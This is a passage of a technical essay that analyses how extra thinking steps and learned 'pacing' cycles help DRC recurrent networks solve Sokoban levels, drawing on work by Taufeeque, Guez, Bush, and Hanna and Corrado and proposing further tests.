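This is only a consistency check, not evidence that the benefit was constant. The shift of 0.28 comes from the finished network alone, and the check compares predictions based on that shift with verbal descriptions of the curves. A benefit that halved or doubled in log-odds during training might also fit those descriptions, depending on how steep the curves are.

The 4.7 points used in this check come from six thinking steps, while the published curve of the gain uses eight. The finished network does slightly worse with more than six steps, so its gain at eight is probably a little below 4.7. This makes little difference to the pattern. With a final gain of 4.5 points, for example, the prediction for 100 million training steps would be 6.8 instead of 7.1.

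The period between 100 and 200 million steps poses a more serious difficulty. At 100 million, the baseline on medium levels was almost exactly where a constant shift in log-odds produces its largest gain. With a constant shift, the gain would then have fallen, slowly at first, reaching 6.6 points at a baseline of 60%. Instead, it grew a little until about 200 million steps. Unless that growth was noise, the benefit was still increasing in log-odds and can only have become constant later.

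The bell-shaped spread of difficulties is also uncertain. The filter that Guez and colleagues used to make the medium set removed many easy levels and may have left a lopsided distribution, in which case the gain from a fixed improvement would peak at a baseline other than 50%. Real networks also don't solve levels in strict order of difficulty. Waiting makes the fully trained DRC(3,3) solve some levels it would otherwise fail and fail some it would otherwise solve, and the net shift could stay constant while both numbers change.

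Even if a constant shift in log-odds fit the benefit of waiting perfectly, it would not identify the cause, because several processes could produce the same shift. The network might also have learned to gain extra thinking time during play by pacing (walking in a cycle without pushing a box), which would reduce the benefit of a forced wait.

### Data that would test it

The direct test requires the solve rates with zero and eight thinking steps at each checkpoint, separately for medium and hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues must have had these numbers to plot the gain. Converting each pair to log-odds would show whether the difference between them stayed constant after 200 million steps. With 50,000 medium levels, the standard error of this difference is roughly 0.008 for the finished network, so a decline from 0.35 to 0.28 would be easy to detect.

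Even without the baseline, the peak height of the medium curve could show whether waiting helped more at the peak than at the end of training. The log-odds shift of 0.28 at the end can produce a gain of at most 7.1 points at any baseline. If the gain peaked clearly above that, waiting must have helped more at the peak in log-odds as well as in points. If it peaked at 5.5 points, with the baseline between 48% and 67%, the benefit must have grown in log-odds after the peak while it shrank in points.

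The finished network allows another test that doesn't need earlier checkpoints. Its gain on hard levels should be 7.0 points if waiting shifts the log-odds equally on both sets, 4.7 if waiting adds the same number of points to both, and 11.5 if it removes the same share of failures from both. The standard error on the hard set is between 0.5 and 0.7 points, small enough to tell these apart. A result near 7 would show that the log-odds scale works across sets of different difficulty, though it would not prove that the shift was constant during training.

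Unfiltered levels could help too, despite the high baseline. A constant shift predicts a gain on them of 1.1 points at 100 million steps, 0.5 at 500 million and 0.2 at the end. The 1,000 test levels are too few to detect this decline, but the Boxoban collection also has 100,000 unfiltered validation levels. If waiting changed the result on 2% of those, the standard error would be about 0.04 points, which is small enough to show whether the gain declines as predicted.

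### The early rise

The same arithmetic applies early in training, when the gain and skill rise together. With a shift of 0.28 in log-odds, a network that solves 5% of medium levels gains 1.5 points from waiting, and one that solves 20% gains 4.9. The gain in points more than triples although the benefit in log-odds is the same. Some of the early rise in any curve measured in points will therefore come from the network learning to solve medium levels at all.

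Bush and colleagues' checkpoints cover this stage of training. Their measure, the newly solved share, is also small when a network can solve almost no levels and is close to solving few others. Its growth over the first 50 million steps is therefore partly a result of growing skill. Comparing solve rates with and without the wait would show how much of that growth remains in log-odds, but the estimate would be imprecise at very low baselines. On 1,000 levels, a network that solves 10 without waiting and 13 with it has a shift of 0.27, but the three-level gain could easily be luck.

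### Different networks at similar levels of skill

Comparing networks shows more clearly that skill does not determine the gain. The ResNet has no memory, so it gains nothing from thinking steps at any stage of training. Yet the fully trained ResNet solves 97.9% of unfiltered levels and 59.4% of medium ones, so it plays better than the DRC(3,3) did 100 million steps into training, when the DRC(3,3) already had most of its gain.

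Being able to use extra time gives the DRC(3,3) no consistent advantage over the ResNet on harder puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues found that checkpoints of the two designs that match on easier levels also do roughly as well as each other on harder ones. When both solve 95.4% of unfiltered levels, the ResNet is 2.1 points ahead on medium levels, and when both solve 97.9%, the DRC(3,3) is 7.2 points ahead.

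These matches are too imprecise to reveal an advantage the size of the thinking-step gain. With 1,000 test levels, the difference between two solve rates near 97.9% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, or somewhat less if the two networks tend to fail on the same levels. Between the two matched scores, each additional point on unfiltered levels corresponds to about 4 more points on medium levels for the ResNet and 7 for the DRC(3,3). A typical matching error therefore shifts the comparison on medium levels by 2 to 5 points. Matching the networks on the 100,000 unfiltered validation levels would reduce this error to a tenth of its size.

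The DRC(1,1) benefits from extra thinking steps even though it is a weaker player. Its gain on medium levels is similar to that of the DRC(3,3), but it solves fewer of them than the ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as a slight exception to the pattern of matched scores because it does consistently worse. The ability to use extra steps evidently does not ensure good results on harder levels.

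Whether the two DRC networks benefit equally again depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose the DRC(1,1) solves 50% of medium levels without waiting and gains 4.7 points from waiting, as the DRC(3,3) does. Its log-odds would then rise by 0.19, a third less than those of the DRC(3,3). The smaller network's underlying benefit would therefore be smaller, which would fit its less accurate plans.

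The DRC(1,9) of Bush and colleagues, another weaker player, solved only an additional 0.8% of medium levels when it waited. The ResNet solved 18.6% of medium levels when it solved 87.8% of unfiltered ones, so the DRC(1,9), which solved 84.9% of unfiltered levels, probably solved around 15% of medium ones without waiting. From that baseline, a shift of 0.28 on the scale would still give a gain of 4.0 points. The measured gain is more than three standard errors lower, so a low baseline is not the main reason it is small.

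Guez and colleagues point out that a DRC(1,9) has the same number of weights as a DRC(1,1), because it only repeats its single layer more often. The DRC(1,1) gains about as much from waiting as the DRC(3,3), which fits the idea that the nine passes before its first move leave the DRC(1,9) with less to gain. However, the two single-layer networks come from different studies, and one was trained for twenty times as long as the other.

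Anokhin and colleagues' two-layer and four-layer networks perform almost identically, although the two-layer network starts with a less complete plan. Testing both with thinking steps would therefore allow a cleaner comparison. If the gain depends on skill, they should benefit equally.

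## Interventions and retraining that test why the gain fades on medium levels

After about 200 million training steps, extra thinking steps helped the DRC(3,3) less and less on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network developed "better heuristics for when to think" on these levels and so became less short-sighted. It may have needed less time to find a good opening, or it may have learned to take extra time on its own by pacing in cycles without pushing a box. In either case, forcing it to wait would help less than before.

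The experiments are good evidence that pacing lets the fully trained network do useful computation, but they do not show that the network paced more as the gain from extra thinking steps shrank during training.

### Cycles in the finished network

Taufeeque and colleagues ran the fully trained DRC(3,3) on medium validation levels, recorded every cycle and merged overlapping ones, which left 13,702 cycles. If they used all 50,000 levels, at most 27% of them contain a cycle.

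The share of playing time that cycles take up follows from another of their results. They trained a probe to detect whether the agent is currently in a cycle, and compared it with a classifier that always answers "yes". That classifier finds every cycle step, so its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share p of steps that belong to cycles. Its F1 score was 0.128, so

2p / (1 + p) = 0.128, which gives p ≈ 0.07.

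About 7% of the steps in the test data were therefore part of a cycle. Some of these steps are unrelated to planning, because once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it also walks in circles until time runs out.

Most cycles start within the first five steps of a level, while the agent is still forming its plan. Giving the agent six thinking steps before its first move eliminated about 75% of these early cycles, which suggests that the cycles are related to its computation.

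However, the agent may not always pace to gain time. In a level with two equally good routes, it took three steps to the right, turned back and went left. When the researchers edited its memory to favour the left route, it went left immediately. The cycle seems to have come from a change of plan after the agent had started walking. A wait would prevent such cycles too, by letting the plan settle first. The cycle probe's F1 score was only 0.31, so there is little sign that the network represents pacing as a distinct activity. But a cycle caused by a change of plan still gives the network more updates before its next push, so it could reduce the benefit of an imposed wait just as purposeful pacing would.

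Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that training would have removed the cycles if they were merely mistakes, since their memoryless ResNet almost never walks in cycles. This comparison is weak. Without memory, the ResNet would make the same choice whenever it returned to the same board, so a single cycle could trap it until the episode ended. A DRC usually loses only a few steps to a cycle, so training discourages cycles much less.

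### Replacing a cycle with thinking steps

In a more direct experiment, the researchers replaced the cycles one at a time. Whenever the network was about to start a cycle of N steps, they held the agent still for N thinking steps instead. They compared its next moves with those it had originally made after the cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the two sequences were identical for at least 30 steps, the median solution length of the training levels. The agent's next moves therefore usually depended on the extra computation, not on the walking.

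Thinking steps did not fully replace cycles. After a real cycle of N steps, the agent started no new cycle in the next N steps in 98.8% of cases, compared with 82.4% after N thinking steps, so it was much more likely to cycle anyway after thinking. This may be because the network receives a slightly different board at every step when the agent walks, but the same board at every thinking step, so its memory can end up in a different state after the same number of updates.

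This experiment does not measure how many levels the network solves thanks to pacing. To measure that, the researchers would have to prevent the cycle without giving the network thinking steps in its place, for example by making the agent take its most probable action that does not lead into the cycle. The drop in the solve rate would estimate how much pacing helps, although some of the drop could come from forcing the agent into unusual moves.

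### Plans during cycles

If the network paces when it needs more computation, its plan should be poor at the start of a cycle and improve during it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with their probe for box movements. They paired each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode where the agent was not in a cycle:

| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---:|---:|
| F1 score at the start, hard levels | 51.1% | 68.1% |
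| Rise in F1 per step, hard levels | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Rise in F1 per step, medium levels | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |
| Growth of the plan per step, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The plan was indeed much worse when a cycle began, and it then improved faster. But a worse plan also has more room to improve. On hard levels, plans at the start of a cycle were 48.9 points short of a perfect score, and the comparison plans were 31.9 points short. Dividing the improvement per step by the shortfall gives

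in cycles: 0.96 / 48.9 ≈ 2.0%

outside cycles: 0.60 / 31.9 ≈ 1.9%

So each step removed about the same fraction of the shortfall whether or not the agent was pacing. The difference in plan length may also be misleading, because every push outside a cycle carries out part of the plan and can shorten the rest.

These results support the view that the network paces when its plan is poor, but they do not show that a pacing step improves the plan more than an ordinary step. Matching pacing steps to ordinary steps by plan quality as well as time would test that. Pacing can help even if the plan improves no faster than usual, because it leaves more time for the plan to improve before the next push.

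### Retraining with a cheaper way to wait

The original DRC(3,3) cannot stand still, so it can only delay a push by walking. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions for 800 million steps with an added no-op action. The penalty for each move was still 0.1. They set the no-op penalty to 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 and trained three networks at each value.

If the agent walks in cycles to delay a push, it should prefer to stand still (a no-op) when that carries a smaller penalty than moving. The networks did use more no-ops when the no-op penalty was smaller. Their total steps in cycles, including no-ops, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly, so no-ops replaced part of the walking. Some walking in cycles remained, and Taufeeque and colleagues allow that a small fraction of cycles may be accidental.

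When a no-op carries a smaller penalty than a move, an agent that predicts it will fail also has a reason to stand still until the time limit. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding all cycles that occur after the agent places its last box in a level. The remaining data are good evidence that many of the original cycles served to delay a push.

The solve rate on medium levels went from 70% to 60% across the range of no-op penalties. Taufeeque and colleagues call the performance similar, but the difference is about twice what the finished network gains from thinking steps. If no-ops simply gave the agent the same computation at a smaller penalty, the solve rate should not have fallen. With three networks per penalty, some of the difference could be chance. The lower penalty might also have made training worse, for instance by encouraging the agent to stand still before it had learned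 to use the time.

### When a wait pays for itself

Because of the discount, training should favour pacing only where it helps enough. A simplified calculation, not taken from the papers, gives an idea of how much is enough. Suppose the network can solve a group of levels that look alike to it with probability p if it starts immediately, and with probability p′ if it first waits n steps. Count only the reward for finishing, and assume that the solution takes the same number of moves in both cases. With a discount of 0.97 per step, waiting pays if

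0.97ⁿ × p′ > p, or p′ / p > 1 / 0.97ⁿ.

For six steps, 0.97⁶ is 0.833. The wait costs about 17% of the later reward, so the chance of success must rise by a factor of 1.20 to make up for it. The table applies the same rule to other waits, starting from the finished network's solve rate of 76.6% on medium levels:

| Steps waited | Necessary rise in the chance of success | Solve rate needed to break even |
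|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.1% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 81.4% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| 6 | 20.1% | 92.0% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 97.7% |

Six thinking steps raise the solve rate to 81.3%, a relative increase of only 6%. Waiting six steps on every medium level would therefore be a bad policy under the training rewards. Even if two steps had produced the whole increase, waiting on every level would at best have left the expected reward unchanged.

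Pacing can still be worthwhile on selected levels. A six-step wait has to add one solved level for every five that the network would have solved anyway. Across the medium set, it adds only about one for every 16, so the network would have to choose levels where the relative gain from waiting is roughly three times the average. The poor plans at the start of cycles suggest that it does this to some extent. A six-step wait can't be worthwhile where the chance of success without it is already above 83%, because the required 20% relative increase would take that chance above 100%.

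The step penalty hardly changes the break-even point, because it also lowers the return from failure. This example assumes a level with a 30-step solution, where an agent that fails keeps losing 0.1 per step until step 120. If the agent would have solved the level anyway, waiting six steps lowers its discounted return by 0.89. If waiting turns a failure into a success, the return rises by 4.37. Waiting therefore raises the average return if it turns at least one failure into a success for every 4.9 levels that the network would have solved anyway, almost the same ratio as before. The calculation still leaves out the rewards for individual boxes. It also leaves out the shorter solutions that waiting sometimes produces, which would offset part of the loss.

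With the retraining experiment's no-op penalty of 0.05, six no-ops lose the agent 0.28 less reward than six moves. The loss from waiting on a level it would have solved anyway falls to 0.61, and the gain from a level solved only because of the wait rises to 4.65. The increase in the chance of success needed to justify waiting therefore drops from about 20% to 13%. A network closely tuned to these rewards should have waited more, but the total waiting time stayed roughly constant. Perhaps few levels fall between the two thresholds, or 800 million steps of training were too few for such fine adjustments.

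The network also shows no sign of making this calculation explicitly. In their work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values representing a plan do not reflect the step penalty. They still interpret the agent's pauses as a way to get more computation when it needs it. A simple rule that delays pushes while the plan is weak could produce this behaviour, and training could have shaped that rule without the network representing the step penalty.

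### How pacing should change during training

The incentive to pace depends on how good the network already is, so it should change during training. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) give a general theory of such incentives. They extend a standard decision problem with "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but not the outside world and earn no reward. They treat earlier work on DRC networks as a different case, in which thinking is computation inside the policy rather than an action the policy selects. Pacing is closer to their kind of thinking, because the network gets the extra computation by choosing moves.

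They prove that a learning step switches the agent from acting to thinking only if the new internal state leads to enough extra reward to make up for the discounted delay. Further thinking stops helping when one more step improves the outcome too little to offset the delay. They also prove that an optimal policy never thinks. If it thought for k steps before choosing an action, it could instead choose that action immediately and avoid multiplying all its later reward by the discount k times.

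A small example in the paper shows how thinking can appear and then disappear. An agent has to walk along a row of ten squares to a goal. It walks the wrong way in one internal state and the right way in the other. After one round of learning, it switches its internal state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks directly from squares near the goal but still thinks first on squares further away. After ten rounds, it no longer thinks on any square.

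Hanna and Corrado also tracked thought actions while a network learned to visit two corners of a 5×5 grid in order. Thoughts initially made up about 30% of its actions, then fell and settled at about 15%, or roughly two in a 14-step episode. A trained agent used one thought to set off for each corner.

Similar curves for the DRC would show whether pacing grew or shrank, but the comparison with the grid network has limits. The grid network had picked up a habit of producing thought actions in pretraining, so part of the fall came from losing useless thoughts. The proof about optimal policies also assumes that the agent can learn the best action for every situation without thinking. A DRC(3,3) may be unable to compute some solutions before its first move, in which case pacing could remain worthwhile on difficult levels however long training lasted.

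Both the theory and the break-even calculation suggest that pacing should eventually decline on levels that become easy. After 100 million steps, the network already solved 95.4% of test levels like those it trains on. From then on, an additional six-step delay could be worthwhile only on the minority of training levels that still looked difficult. If the network got better at timing its extra thinking, it could therefore pace less on most levels and more on a few, and the total number of cycles could fall even as pacing became more useful.

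### Pacing, less need for time, or a rising baseline

All the cycle counts come from networks at the end of training, so nobody has shown that pacing increased while the gain fell. A rising baseline can explain the decline without any change in pacing. In the earlier calculation, a constant shift in log-odds made the gain shrink on medium levels but not on hard ones.

The results on hard levels don't fit well with the idea that pacing replaced the imposed wait. In their public summary, Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent paces to get enough computation on harder levels. If more pacing had caused the decline, the gain should have fallen on hard levels too, unless pacing provides too little of the time the agent needs there. The published curves show no such fall. On present evidence, a rising baseline is the simpler explanation, and a reduced need for time on medium levels also fits.

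These explanations overlap, because pacing raises the baseline whenever it helps the network solve a level. Pacing could be one reason the baseline rose even if the shift in log-odds were constant. To separate the explanations, researchers need to know how the network came to solve the levels that used to require an imposed wait.

The raw number of cycles at each checkpoint would be a misleading measure of pacing, because an untrained network moves almost at random, and a step left followed by a step right already makes a cycle. Early checkpoints could therefore have the most cycles, even though none of them helps. A better measure would be the number of early cycles that disappear after six thinking steps, combined with the replacement test. If this number rose after 200 million steps, pacing could have contributed to the decline. If it stayed flat or fell, increased pacing would be an unlikely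 cause, though the network might have become better at choosing when to pace. The changes could be small, since a decline of one percentage point in the gain corresponds to only 500 of the 50,000 medium levels.

Researchers could also compare the gain between levels where the network paces and levels where it does not. If pacing already provides the necessary time, an imposed wait should add little on the levels with pacing. But the network paces when its plan is poor, so those levels are probably harder and leave more room for improvement. Comparing the two groups at a single checkpoint would therefore mix the effect of pacing with the effect of difficulty.

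Following the same levels through training avoids much of this problem. Researchers could take the levels that the checkpoint at 200 million steps solves only with eight thinking steps, and have the finished network play them without a wait. If it paces on many of them before its first push and then solves them, they could block the cycles and see whether it fails again. Failure would be strong evidence that pacing has replaced the imposed wait. If it solves most of them without pacing, the network has learned to find the solution in less time. Some levels would change from failed to solved between any two checkpoints, so researchers would also need to make the same comparison on levels of similar solution length that the earlier checkpoint failed both with and without the wait.

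Retraining would be the most direct test. Researchers could add a penalty for returning to an earlier game state without pushing a box, train the network for two billion steps, and measure the gain from thinking steps throughout. If the gain on medium levels still declined after the penalty had nearly eliminated pacing, pacing would not be necessary for the decline. If the gain stayed near its peak while the baseline rose as before, the rising baseline could not fully explain the decline.

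Changing the discount to 0.99 per step would test the incentive itself. A six-step wait would then need to raise the chance of success by only 6.2% to be worthwhile, close to the 6% it achieves on medium levels now. The network should therefore pace more, and imposed waits should help it less. However, this would also change how strongly the network prefers quick rewards from easy boxes, so the result would be harder to interpret than that of a penalty on cycles.
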